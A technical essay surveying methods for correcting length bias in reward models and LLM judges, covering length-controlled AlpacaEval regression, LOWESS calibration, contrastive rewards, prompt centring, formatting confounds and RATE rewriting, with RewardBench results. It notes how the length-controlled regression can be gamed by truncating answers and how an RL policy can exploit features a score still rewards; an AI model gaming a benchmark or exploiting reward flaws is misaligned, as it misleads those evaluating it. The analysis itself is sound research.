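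Someone could manipulate a regression like this by cutting all of a model's answers to a few characters except the very good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The short answers would lose, the regression would attribute those losses to length, and the predicted win rate at equal length would be high. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. They then added a weak penalty on large values of $\phi_m$, so that the model term explains as much as it can before the length term does, and the length-controlled rate fell to 12.2%. A simpler correction, which averages the win rate on instructions where the model's answer is longer with the win rate where it is shorter, did far worse. The same manipulation gained 40.8 points under it, because a few examples can determine one of the two averages.

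The regression also needs variation in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), a paper on preference tuning, points out that if a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, the data can't show how good they would be at equal length. The tanh in the equation is then close to 1 on every instruction, and the length term becomes a constant that the fit cannot separate from the model term. The penalty on $\phi_m$ shifts that constant into the model term, so a consistently wordy model probably keeps part of its length bonus. The paper says one of its own results may contain an error of this kind. A version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose answers had grown by 1,883 characters on average got a length-controlled win rate that seemed too high given its score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known correct answers. The paper suggests prompting such models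 for shorter or longer answers to create that variation.

Dubois and colleagues encouraged others to try post-hoc correction in RLHF, but their own regression can't be used there unchanged. It requires the identity of the model and instruction behind each answer, as Huang and colleagues note, and a general reward model doesn't have this information. The method can grade models, but it also can't choose between one model's answers to the same instruction, because it predicts the adjusted win rate from the model and instruction terms alone and so gives those answers the same prediction.

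### Margins from a pairwise judge

Huang and colleagues' LOWESS correction for pairwise judges keeps what is particular to each answer. With $p$ for the judge's probability that an answer beats the baseline's, and $\hat m$ for the average margin at each difference in length, the calibrated margin is

$$\Delta_{\text{cal}} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \hat m\big(|y| - |y_b|\big).$$

If the judge gives an answer an 80% chance of beating the baseline's, its margin is 1.39. If the answer is 600 characters longer than the baseline's and the average margin at that difference is 0.9, subtracting that average leaves a calibrated margin of 0.49, which converts back to 62%. The model's corrected win rate is the average of these converted probabilities over all instructions.

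Converting probabilities to margins stretches the ends of the scale. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by less than a percentage point, but their margins are 4.6 and 6.9. A probability of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite margin, so the user has to clip such values first.

Unlike the regression of Dubois and colleagues, this version doesn't guarantee that the baseline has a 50% win rate against itself. The curve at a length difference of zero is the average margin of answers as long as the baseline's. Most models on the leaderboard are weaker than GPT-4 Turbo, so this value is probably negative, and subtracting it along with the rest of the curve raises every model's margin. If it is −1.5, the baseline's margin against itself goes from 0 to 1.5 and its win rate from 50% to 82%. Subtracting $\hat m(|y|-|y_b|) - \hat m(0)$ instead would remove only the part that changes with length. Adding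 the same constant to every margin has little effect on the order of the models, so the constant matters mainly to readers who interpret the results as win rates.

A second difference between the methods can affect how models are ranked. Dubois and colleagues estimate the effect of length separately for each model, from the instructions on which its answers are longer or shorter. A single curve fitted to all models also reflects differences between the models. On the leaderboard of March 2024, Falcon-7B-Instruct wrote 478 characters on average and won 2.1% of its comparisons, while GPT-4 Turbo wrote 2,049. The length-controlled regression raises Falcon's win rate only to 4.0%, so by that estimate its short answers explain little of its poor performance. In a single curve, such a model's poor margins would be treated as evidence that short answers do badly. Even so, the two methods gave similar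 rankings in Huang and colleagues' tests.

### Subtracting the score of a reference answer

A reward model that scores answers one at a time can also use a reference. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sampled $k$ answers to each prompt from the model before reinforcement learning, scored them, and subtracted their mean score from the reward during PPO:

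$$r_{\text{con}}(q,y) = r(q,y) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(q, y_j^{\text{ref}}).$$

The contrastive reward is an answer's score minus the average score of the starting model's answers to the same prompt. An answer that scores 4 gets −0.2 if these reference answers average 4.2, and one that scores 2 gets 0.5 if they average 1.5.

To see what happens to length bias, write the score as quality plus a length part plus a constant $c(q)$ for the prompt. The references have the same constant, so it cancels:

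$$r_{\text{con}}(q,y) = \big[r^*(q,y) - \bar r^*_{\text{ref}}(q)\big] + \big[b(|y|) - \bar b_{\text{ref}}(q)\big].$$

Subtracting the average reference score leaves the length part $b(|y|)$ in place. The reference's own length bonus, $\bar b_{\text{ref}}(q)$, is the same for every answer to the prompt, so subtracting it doesn't change the gaps between their scores. Suppose an answer of 800 characters scores 2.0, one of 400 characters scores 1.6, and the references average 1.5. The contrastive rewards are 0.5 and 0.1, so the longer answer still leads by 0.4, even if that lead came entirely from length.

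Removing the bias takes a further regression, of the score difference on the length difference:

$$r(q,y) - \bar r_{\text{ref}}(q) \approx a + k_\ell\,\big(|y| - \bar\ell_{\text{ref}}(q)\big).$$

Here $\bar\ell_{\text{ref}}(q)$ is the mean length of the references. The slope $k_\ell$ is the average value of an extra character, and the intercept $a$ is the policy's average advantage over the starting model at equal length. The correction subtracts only the $k_\ell$ term from the reward. This method is similar to the length-controlled regression, but it uses a straight line instead of the tanh and the reference score instead of the difficulty term.

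Shen and colleagues argue that the subtraction gives less weight to prompts on which the reward model is unreliable; they did not design it to correct for length. They prove, for rewards of 0 or 1, that the average contrastive reward on a prompt shrinks as the reward model's error rates rise. With Llama-7B models, evaluators preferred their method to plain PPO by 6 to 28 percentage points on four test sets (GPT-4 judged the answers, and people decided the cases where its verdicts were tied or inconsistent). But the subtraction shifts all scores on a prompt by the same amount, which doesn't change which policy maximizes the KL-regularized objective, so the gains must come from its effect on how training approaches that policy.

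Lower noise is one likely reason. Another may be scale, because Shen and colleagues' PPO code divides rewards by their running standard deviation. Removing the reward differences between prompts lowers that deviation, which makes the gaps between answers to the same prompt larger relative to the KL penalty. Lamparth and colleagues describe the same effect for reward normalization in general. If it occurs here, it also enlarges the gaps due to length.

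Prompt difficulty, too, should sometimes stay in the score. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied dataset filtering, where a developer keeps the highest-scoring answers from many prompts together. They took 378 prompts with four answers each from HelpSteer, a dataset with human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, and kept the top 30% of answers according to each of six reward models. The answers selected using raw scores had a mean rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. Subtracting the mean score of twelve reference answers per prompt lowered the mean rating of the selected answers for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, even though it did not change the order of answers within each prompt.

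So in these models, differences in score between prompts still contained useful information about quality, even though preference training does not constrain them. The result also depended on the model that wrote the references, with Phi-3.5-mini's doing less damage than the same number from Qwen3-1.7B or Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The Qwen and Llama references were two to three times as long as the HelpSteer answers, so a reward model with length bias would have raised their scores, and subtracting those scores would have removed a different amount from each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did not isolate this effect.

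### Why pooled and within-prompt trends disagree

Prompt differences also distort the length trend itself. Suppose prompt P asks for a short fact and has answers of 200 and 400 characters, both with a score of 1. Prompt Q asks for an explanation and has answers of 1,000 and 1,200 characters, both with a score of 3. The reward model shows no preference for length on either prompt. Yet a straight line through the four points has a slope of about 0.00235 per character, and subtracting it gives these results:

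| Prompt | Length | Score | Fitted trend | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 200 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| P | 400 | 1 | 1.29 | −0.29 |
| Q | 1,000 | 3 | 2.71 | 0.29 |
| Q | 1,200 | 3 | 3.18 | −0.18 |

The longer answer now scores about 0.47 lower than the shorter one on both prompts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that people prefer the longer answer falls from 50% to 38%. Across the four answers, the calibrated scores have no linear correlation with length, so the correction would pass a check on the pooled data.

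The pooled slope is a weighted average of two others:

$$k_{\text{pooled}} = w\,k_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,k_{\text{between}}.$$

The within-prompt slope $k_{\text{within}}$ compares answers to the same prompt, and the between-prompt slope $k_{\text{between}}$ compares average answers across prompts. The weight $w$ is the share of the variance in length that lies within prompts. In the example, the within-prompt slope is 0 and the between-prompt slope is 0.0025 points per character (2 points over 800 characters). Only one seventeenth of the variance in length lies within prompts, so the pooled slope is close to the between-prompt slope. Lamparth and colleagues derive a version of this decomposition for any number of features, and note that it probably matters for length because harder prompts tend to get longer answers.

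A pooled straight-line correction can also make the opposite error and leave a length bias untouched. If P's answers score 1.0 and 1.2 and Q's score 0.95 and 1.15, the longer answer scores 0.2 higher on each prompt, but the pooled slope is exactly zero.

The problem is worse than ordinary confounding because the between-prompt slope is partly arbitrary. Adding two points to both of Q's scores doesn't change which answer the reward model prefers, but it doubles the pooled slope, and the longer answers score 0.94 lower than the shorter ones after correction. Subtracting four points from Q's original scores instead reverses the slope's sign, and the longer answers score 0.47 higher. Two reward models with the same preferences within every prompt can therefore get different corrections, even opposite ones.

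LOWESS doesn't solve this. With only P and Q, a sufficiently flexible curve could stay flat around each prompt and jump in between, but that can fail with many prompts. For example, their average answer lengths might be spread evenly over a wide range, with scores that rise by 0.0025 for each character of average length. Each prompt has two answers with equal scores, one 100 characters longer than its average and one 100 shorter. Half the answers of any given length then come from prompts with a higher average and half from prompts with a lower one, so their mean score rises by 0.0025 per character except near the ends of the range. The curve has this slope at any bandwidth, so after correction the longer answer loses by 0.5 on nearly every prompt.

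In real reward models too, the correlation between score and length within a prompt can differ from the correlation across all answers. Fein and colleagues correct for length by editing the reward model's internal activations, and they estimate the effect of length from long and short answers to the same prompt. AllenAI-Llama-8B slightly prefers shorter answers within a prompt, so removing that preference should raise the scores of long answers. On RewardBench 2, the correlation across all answers rose from 0.369 to 0.441, so by that measure the correction made this model's length bias worse. The difference between the two correlations may also explain why the within-prompt correlation rose in Lamparth and colleagues' test of LOWESS.

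### Centring by prompt

The remedy is to subtract each prompt's mean score from its scores and each prompt's mean length from its lengths, and only then fit the line. For answer $i$ to prompt $q$, with bars for the prompt means, the slope is

$$k_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_{q,i} (\ell_{qi} - \bar \ell_q)(r_{qi} - \bar r_q)}{\sum_{q,i} (\ell_{qi} - \bar \ell_q)^2}.$$

For P and Q, every centred score is zero, so the slope is zero and the correction changes nothing. Adding a constant to all scores on a prompt doesn't affect the slope, because subtracting the prompt's mean removes the constant. When every prompt has two answers, the centred regression is the same as regressing the score difference on the length difference with no intercept.

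The centred values are used only to estimate the slope. The correction can subtract either $k_{\text{within}}\,\ell$ or $k_{\text{within}}(\ell - \bar\ell_q)$ from the original score. The two versions differ by a constant for each prompt, so they lead to the same optimal policy, as Lamparth and colleagues show. The second seems safer for filtering a dataset across prompts because it leaves each prompt's average score unchanged, and the HelpSteer results suggest that those averages are worth keeping.

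Centring reduces the amount of usable data. A prompt with one answer contributes nothing, since its centred score and length are both zero. A prompt with $n$ answers contributes $n-1$ independent comparisons, so two answers per prompt give half as many comparisons as scores, and five give 80% as many. RewardBench's 5,970 scores give 2,985 differences. The 300,000 scores that Huang and colleagues used for preference tuning, five to a prompt, would give 240,000 comparisons. A developer whose calibration set has a single answer per prompt has to sample and score more answers.

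Answers to the same prompt also tend to have similar lengths, which makes the slope less certain. In the example of P and Q, centring cuts the sum of squared length deviations from 680,000 to 40,000. If the noise in the scores stayed the same, the standard error of the slope would be about four times as large. In practice the increase is smaller, because differences between prompts no longer add to the noise.

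Smoothing centred scores against centred lengths can misfit a curved trend, because it treats a step from 300 to 500 characters like one from 2,000 to 2,200, although the bonus for length may flatten out well before 2,000. It is better to keep the original lengths and fit $r = c_q + b(|y|)$, where $c_q$ is a separate constant for each prompt and $b$ is a curve shared by all prompts. The user can alternate between fitting the curve to the scores minus the current constants and setting each constant to the prompt's average score minus the curve's average over its answers. After enough rounds, the curve reflects only differences within prompts.

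The within-prompt slope still depends on which models wrote the answers. Among five samples from one model, it reflects that model's ordinary variation in length. On AlpacaEval, the answers to each instruction come from many models, so if stronger models write longer answers, the slope includes some of their advantage. Centring by prompt doesn't remove that advantage, so the regression would also need a separate constant for each model, like the model term in length-controlled AlpacaEval.

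## When the calibrated score measures quality

Even a careful estimate of the length trend doesn't show how much of it is bias, because longer answers may be better. Huang and colleagues make an assumption about how much is bias, and their argument has four premises.

One premise is that the score splits into a quality part $r^*$ and a length part $b$. Because $b$ depends only on length, a thousand extra characters add the same bonus to a poem as to a proof. If the real bonus is large on open questions and zero on maths, a single curve estimates something in between, so it corrects too little on open questions and too much on maths. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) splits the score the same way but penalizes the length part while training the reward model.

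Huang and colleagues also assume that the answers cover the range of lengths densely and that the bias varies slowly, meaning that $|b(\ell_1) - b(\ell_2)| < K\,|\ell_1 - \ell_2|$ for some constant $K$. The user can then estimate the bias at one length from answers of nearby lengths. If $K$ is 0.001 points per character and the window reaches 500 characters each way, the window average differs from $b$ by at most 0.5 points, and usually by much less because errors on the two sides cancel. A larger calibration set permits a narrower window, which reduces this error.

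The remaining premise is independence, and more data don't help if it fails. Huang and colleagues state it for pairs of answers to the same prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^*(q,y_1) - r^*(q,y_2) \,\big|\, |y_1|, |y_2|\big] = 0.$$

Under the pairwise condition, the lengths of two answers to a prompt give no hint about which is better. This is enough only for a trend estimated within prompts. A regression on pooled scores also requires the average true reward, taken over all answers of a given length whatever their prompt, to be the same at every length. In the earlier example of prompts P and Q, suppose the two answers to each prompt are equally good. The pairwise condition then holds exactly, but the pooled line still penalizes the longer answer on both prompts.

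### What the regression removes

Write $g(\ell)$ for the average true reward of answers of length $\ell$ in the calibration set. A perfect regression recovers the average score at each length,

$$m(\ell) = \mathbb{E}\big[r \,\big|\, |y|=\ell\big] = b(\ell) + g(\ell),$$

and subtracting it gives

$$r(q,y) - m(|y|) = r^*(q,y) - g(|y|).$$

The calibrated score is therefore the answer's true reward minus $g$, the average true reward at its length. If $g$ is constant, the calibrated score equals the true reward up to a constant and ranks every pair of answers correctly. If $g$ rises with length, the correction subtracts $g(|y_1|) - g(|y_2|)$ from the lead of a longer answer $y_1$ over a shorter one $y_2$, even though this amount reflects true reward and not length bias.

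The bias $b$ cancels, so the calibrated score is the same whether the bias was large or small. An unbiased reward model also ends up with $r^* - g$, so the correction makes it worse unless $g$ is constant. But if quality falls with length as fast as the bias rises, the scores show no trend with length, and the correction leaves the whole bias in place.

The correlation between a reward model's scores and length reflects $b + g$, so it can be weak when the bias is strong, and an unbiased model can have a strong correlation. This matters for Huang and colleagues' conclusion that calibration hardly disturbs unbiased models, which they based on finding that it reverses few preferences in reward models whose scores correlate weakly with length.

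### The right strength in a linear case

Let $L$ be length in standard deviations from the mean, and let $u$ be the part of quality that has nothing to do with length. Suppose

$$r^* = 0.2L + u, \qquad r = 0.5L + u.$$

The bias is $0.3L$, but the regression slope is 0.5, so subtracting the full fitted term removes the useful $0.2L$ along with the bias and leaves only $u$. At strength $\gamma$, the calibrated score is $(0.5 - 0.5\gamma)L + u$. This equals the true reward, $0.2L + u$, when $\gamma = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6$.

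Suppose a long answer has $L = 1$ and $u = 0$, and a short one has $L = -1$ and $u = 0.3$. The long answer's true quality is 0.2 and the short answer's is 0.1. The raw scores rank them correctly but put the long answer ahead by 0.7, which is far too much. Full subtraction puts the short answer ahead by 0.3. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the long answer leads by 0.1, which matches the true difference.

For a bias slope $k_b$ and a quality slope $k_q$, the right strength is

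$$\gamma^* = \frac{k_b}{k_b + k_q}.$$

Without correction, the score's slope against length is wrong by $|k_b|$, and after full subtraction it is wrong by $|k_q|$. Full subtraction therefore helps only if bias varies more strongly with length than quality does.

| Bias slope | Quality slope | Fitted slope | Right γ | Error in slope, uncorrected | Error in slope, full subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
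| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | none | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In the last row, the reward model undervalues long answers, yet its scores still rise with length because the long answers are better. The right correction would add the trend instead of subtracting it.

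When the trends are curved, a single value of $\gamma$ is exact at every length only if $b$ and $g$ have the same shape. Suppose extra detail improves answers up to 1,000 characters and adds nothing after that, while the bias keeps rising. The right strength is then below 1 for short answers and exactly 1 for long ones. Lamparth and colleagues make the related point that rescaling can fix an overcorrection caused by subtracting too large a multiple, but generally can't fix one caused by removing a feature with real value.

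### What scores and lengths cannot show

The scores $r = 0.5L + u$ fit the case above, where the right strength is 0.6. They fit equally well if the true reward is $u$ and the bias is $0.5L$, so that $\gamma$ should be 1, or if the true reward is $0.5L + u$ and there is no bias, so that $\gamma$ should be 0. In general, adding a function $h(|y|)$ to the quality part and subtracting it from the bias leaves every score unchanged. A larger calibration set therefore gives a more precise estimate of the sum but doesn't help determine how much of it is quality and how much is bias.

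More elaborate methods have the same limit. Ng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method recovers the features that are independent of length, which in the linear example means $u$. It would remove a quality such as thoroughness, which tends to come with length.

Choosing $\gamma$ therefore requires some outside information about quality or the effect of length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that even knowing the true reward of every answer in the calibration set isn't enough to tell whether tuning on the corrected score will improve a language model. They construct four cases that share the same data and corrections and differ only in the model before tuning. The outcome ranges from success to a loss of true reward, because each tuned model writes answers that the calibration set doesn't represent.

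### Labels from people

Human preferences can supply the missing information if people judge length fairly. Suppose their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with log-odds

$$a\,\big(\Delta r_{\text{cal}} + k_q\,\Delta L\big),$$

where $\Delta r_{\text{cal}}$ is the difference in fully calibrated scores. Pairs of equal length give $a$, which shows how well the score tracks quality when length plays no part. They can't determine $\gamma$ on their own, because subtracting a length trend never changes a comparison between equally long answers. Pairs of different lengths then give $k_q$, and $\gamma^* = 1 - k_q/k$, with $k$ for the fitted slope.

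In the linear example with $a = 1$, if two answers had equal calibrated scores and their lengths differed by one standard deviation, people would choose the longer one 55% of the time. Telling 55% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 400 such pairs. Labeling them takes little work compared with training a new reward model, but it gives up the method's advantage of needing no labels.

The difference in length must also vary from pair to pair. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a study of social biases, regresses the outcome of each comparison on the difference in length in tokens and takes the intercept as the result at equal length. On WinoGender, where the two sentences differ only in a pronoun, the swap changes length by a constant amount, so the regression can't separate the effect of length from that of the pronoun. The paper's results on utilitarianism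 show that a clear preference for length need not do much harm. All five reward models preferred the longer candidate, and each extra token added 0.07 to 0.14 to the log-odds, so ten extra tokens would raise a candidate's chance of being preferred from 50% to between 67% and 80%. Yet accuracy at equal length was within 0.03 of the raw accuracy, probably because the longer candidate was wrong about as often as it was right.

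A harder problem is that people may have a length bias too. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was prompted to write the answers at three quality levels, and the better answer was almost always the longer one. In a follow-up, the researchers kept each excellent answer but regenerated the weaker answer paired with it, making it longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter before. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these pairs, and their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

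Yang and colleagues split the original advantage of 20.3 points over chance by assuming that the reversal changes only the sign of the length effect. They attribute 13.3 points, about 66%, to length and the other 7.0 to everything else. The 95% interval for the remaining share runs from 6% to 57%. They caution that the longer versions may contain more useful material, so even with expert labels, the 13.3 points could be bias, substance or both.

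In the original comparisons, a larger gap in length didn't make the lawyers more likely to choose the longer answer. They may have responded mainly to which answer was longer. The decomposition can't represent that preference with a function $b$ of each answer's length. If the longer answer gets the same bonus whatever the gap, then among answers of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 characters, the longer answer in every pair gets one bonus. But differences in $b$ add up, so if 1,000 characters gets one bonus over 500, and 1,500 gets one over 1,000, then 1,500 must get two over 500.

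Ng and colleagues also consider the case where nobody has named the bias in advance. They try to recover the factors that all annotators use, which works only if the annotators share no spurious factor. If they all favour long answers, the method will treat length as part of quality, even with many annotators.

### Rewriting answers

The other approach is to change an answer's length, keep its content, and measure how the score changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses this to estimate the causal effect of an attribute on a reward model's scores. The usual comparison, the average score of long answers minus that of short ones, also includes the effects of everything else that differs between them. Asking a language model to rewrite each answer at the other length removes most of those differences, but the rewriter also makes other changes, such as fixing typos.

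RATE deals with this by rewriting twice. For a long answer $y$, it compares a shortened version with a version that the rewriter has shortened and then lengthened again:

$$\delta = r\big(q, \text{lengthen}(\text{shorten}(y))\big) - r\big(q, \text{shorten}(y)\big).$$

For a short answer the order is reversed. Both texts in each comparison have been through the rewriter, so its habits should cancel.

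Reber and colleagues tested this on an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6 under FsfairX. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. RATE instead compares this rewrite with a second one that starts with a vowel again. The second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. In a test on length, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and selected reviews so that the positive ones tended to be longer. As this correlation increased, the effect of length estimated by the simple comparison grew, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

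On several high-ranking reward models from RewardBench, RATE estimated much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison did. Reber and colleagues conclude that the apparent length bias may be mostly an artifact of the evaluation. Their result is evidence against the independence assumption, because it suggests that much of the trend comes from other properties of long answers, some of which may be good.

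An estimate like this could set $\gamma$. Suppose lengthening adds 300 characters on average and raises the score by 0.18, or 0.0006 per character. If the fitted trend rises by 0.001 per character, $\gamma$ should be about 0.6. The rewrites are affordable, since producing both for 25,000 reviews cost about $60.

But RATE has two weaknesses when the attribute is length. Its proof assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score separately from the attribute. The assumption about direction seems doubtful here, because shortening an answer loses details and lengthening it again requires inventing new ones. RATE also measures only what the reward model responds to, not whether the score is deserved. A longer version deserves a higher score if it adds a helpful example, but a lower one if it adds filler.

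Fein and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty in their maths test by holding correctness fixed. They require only that extra words never make the reward model prefer a wrong answer, not that long and short answers score the same on average. By this standard, the four newer reward models are biased against length, even though their scores rise with length across RewardBench 2. If the maths result holds more widely, these models resemble the case in the last row of the table, where subtracting the trend increases the error. That is uncertain, because the two results come from different prompts and some penalty for padding is fair.

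### Prompts where length matters

Quality depends on length for some prompts. A proof needs room for all its steps, and code that handles unusual inputs is longer than code that doesn't. On a calibration set made up of such prompts, $k_q$ is positive and full subtraction removes deserved reward. If many long answers in the set are instead padded with repetition, $k_q$ is negative, the fitted slope is smaller than the bias, and full subtraction removes too little of the bias.

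Huang and colleagues discuss a case of this second sort, in which every prompt ends with the request to "generate contents as concise as you can". (They write that true reward would then be positively correlated with length, but they must mean negatively.) They reply that independence is meant to hold for a general set of prompts, and that users who know their prompts are special can adjust $\gamma$.

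The calibrated score can measure quality even if quality depends on length on individual prompts, as long as those trends average out. Suppose quality rises by 0.2 per unit of length on half the prompts and falls by 0.2 on the other half, with the same spread of lengths in both halves and a bias of $0.3L$ throughout. Quality then has no overall trend with length, so the fitted slope is exactly 0.3. Subtracting it leaves the true slopes of 0.2 and −0.2. A developer could therefore fit the trend on a broad set of prompts and apply it to a narrower set, such as proofs, if the bias is the same there.

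The argument weakens if answers to the two kinds of prompt differ in length, as they usually will. Answers to requests for brevity are mostly short and proofs are mostly long, so average quality falls with length among short answers and rises with length among long ones. A straight line might not fit this U shape and would then remove only the bias, but LOWESS is more flexible and would fit the U, so it would subtract real differences in quality along with the bias.

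Huang and colleagues don't measure whether independence holds on their own data, and it is doubtful on two of their three calibration sets. On RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer is right 60% of the time, and about 90% on the Chat Hard subset. On AlpacaEval, weak models like Falcon-7B-Instruct reduce the average quality of short answers, so the judge's bias doesn't fully explain their lower scores. Independence is more plausible on the preference-tuning set, where one model writes all the answers to a prompt, but nobody has checked it against human labels.

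Adjusting $\gamma$ is a reasonable remedy only if the user has a measure of quality to guide it. RewardBench has labels, and the average gain there was largest at $\gamma = 1.4$, as expected when short answers tend to be right. That value reflects how RewardBench was built and probably won't be the best choice for other data. For preference tuning, Huang and colleagues compared values of $\gamma$ by the length-controlled win rate. This measure sets the whole estimated effect of length to zero, so it can't detect when a correction has removed too much of the benefit of length.

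### Features correlated with length

Long answers also tend to have more lists, headings and bold text. Let $M$ be the number of such features, standardized like $L$, and suppose the two have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose also that the reward model gives a bonus for each:

$$r = u + 0.3L + 0.2M.$$

A regression on length alone finds a slope of $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, because length partly stands in for formatting. Subtracting it leaves

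$$u - 0.1L + 0.2M.$$

The calibrated score has no correlation with length, but it now penalizes length among answers with the same amount of formatting. A long answer in plain prose ($L = 1$, $M = 0$) loses 0.1, while a short one full of bullet points ($L = -1$, $M = 1$) gains 0.3. At a fixed length, the full bonus for formatting remains. In reinforcement learning, a policy can then exploit the features that the score still rewards.

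The result is also wrong if the formatting bonus is deserved. The true reward is then $u + 0.2M$, which doesn't depend on length directly, but long answers are still better on average because they are better organized. The regression counts that advantage as length bias. The right strength is $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$. Independence therefore fails whenever long answers have more of anything valuable, even if length itself adds no value.

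Joint fitting separates the two slopes. It looks for the combination of $L$ and $M$ that best predicts the score:

$$\begin{pmatrix} k_L \\ k_M \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 0.40 \\ 0.35 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix holds the correlations between the features, and the vector on the right holds each feature's slope when fitted alone. By the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, the joint slope for length equals the slope from regressing the score on the part of length that formatting does not predict.

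The user can now choose what to subtract. Subtracting only $0.3L$ leaves the formatting bonus unchanged, as Lamparth and colleagues prove for any number of features. The corrected score still has a covariance of 0.1 with length because formatted answers are longer, so someone checking the raw correlation would wrongly conclude that the correction had failed. Subtracting $0.3L + 0.2M$ removes both bonuses and leaves $u$.

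Joint slopes are less precise when the features are correlated. A correlation of $\rho$ multiplies their variance by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which is 1.3 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 5.3 at $\rho = 0.9$. Joint LOWESS also needs answers that are close in both features, which are harder to find than answers close in length alone.

Each added feature must also be assumed independent of quality. Subtracting the joint trend leaves the true reward minus its average among answers with the same length and formatting, so it removes any differences in quality that those features jointly predict. A developer who keeps adding features that predict the score will eventually include some that people rightly care about, such as the number of correct steps in a proof. Subtracting the trend for that feature would remove much of what the score is meant to measure.

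## Tests on fixed preference pairs

The quickest way to test a correction is to take pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, and count how often the better one scores higher before and after the correction. This requires no new answers or training, so Huang and colleagues could run the test on 79 models.

### RewardBench

The scores came from the RewardBench leaderboard of August 2024. The benchmark has four parts (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning), and a model's result is the average of its accuracies on them, so each part counts equally whatever its size. Of the 79 models, 33 were ordinary reward models and 46 were language models tuned with DPO. The DPO models can also score answers because, by the formula behind DPO, the log-ratio $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)}$ between the tuned model and its starting model acts as a reward.

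The table gives the change in the RewardBench result, in points.

| Correction | 33 reward models: average | Best | Worst | 46 DPO models: average | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, 0.001 per character | 2.18 | 5.97 | −1.76 | 0.66 | 3.48 | −0.40 |
| Local average | 2.29 | 8.34 | −2.73 | 0.67 | 8.86 | −21.65 |
| LOWESS | 2.93 | 9.01 | −1.03 | 1.60 | 9.50 | −3.71 |
| Fixed penalty, then LOWESS | 3.11 | 9.22 | −1.02 | 1.68 | 9.51 | −3.69 |

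LOWESS lowered the results of only five of the 33 reward models, by about one point at most. Adding the fixed penalty before LOWESS gave slightly better results, although the two procedures should be mathematically the same.

Strong reward models also improved. Five of the 33 beat GPT-4 Turbo's result of 85.1 before correction, and nine did after the combined correction. LOWESS alone raised the highest-ranked reward model's result from 90.3 to 92.1, close to the leaderboard's best result at the time, 92.7. Huang and colleagues also tried averaging the standardized scores of two reward models, a common way to make scores more reliable. LOWESS on a single model beat most of these pairs, perhaps because averaging two models that are both biased toward long answers does not remove the bias.

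The gains were larger for reward models whose scores rose more steeply with length. The rank correlation between a model's length preference and its gain was 0.47 on the whole benchmark and 0.76 on Chat Hard.

The fixed penalty did worse mainly because one constant can't suit reward models whose scores have different scales. Eurus-RM-7b's scores run from about −1,000 to 1,000, so the penalty hardly affected them, and their correlation with length stayed at 0.31. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM's scores had almost no correlation with length before the penalty (−0.04), but clearly favored short answers after it (−0.30). LOWESS left both models with a correlation close to zero.

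Results for the DPO models are less reliable because the starting model is missing for some of them, which makes their log-ratios noisier. Most of the DPO log-ratios are also so large that a penalty of 0.001 per character has no effect. The local average lowered Qwen1.5-72B-Chat's result from 71.5 to 49.9, about what guessing would give. LOWESS never lowered a result by more than 3.7 points, possibly because its robustness weights limit the effect of extreme log-ratios.

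### Correcting for formatting

Huang and colleagues repeated the test with a count of headers, lists and bold text in place of length. The average gain across the 33 reward models was 1.86 points with LOWESS and 1.81 with the local average. These gains are smaller than those for length, which they take as a sign that length bias is more widespread than formatting bias.

The two features are hard to separate, though, and part of the 1.86 points is probably due to length. Correcting for both features at once gained 2.58 points (with changes for individual models between −1.17 and 8.76), slightly less than correcting for length alone. If the two corrections fixed different mistakes, the combined gain should have been much larger.

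### The lean towards short answers

RewardBench is an unusually favourable test for a length correction, because the shorter answer is better in 60% of its pairs and in about 90% of its Chat Hard pairs.

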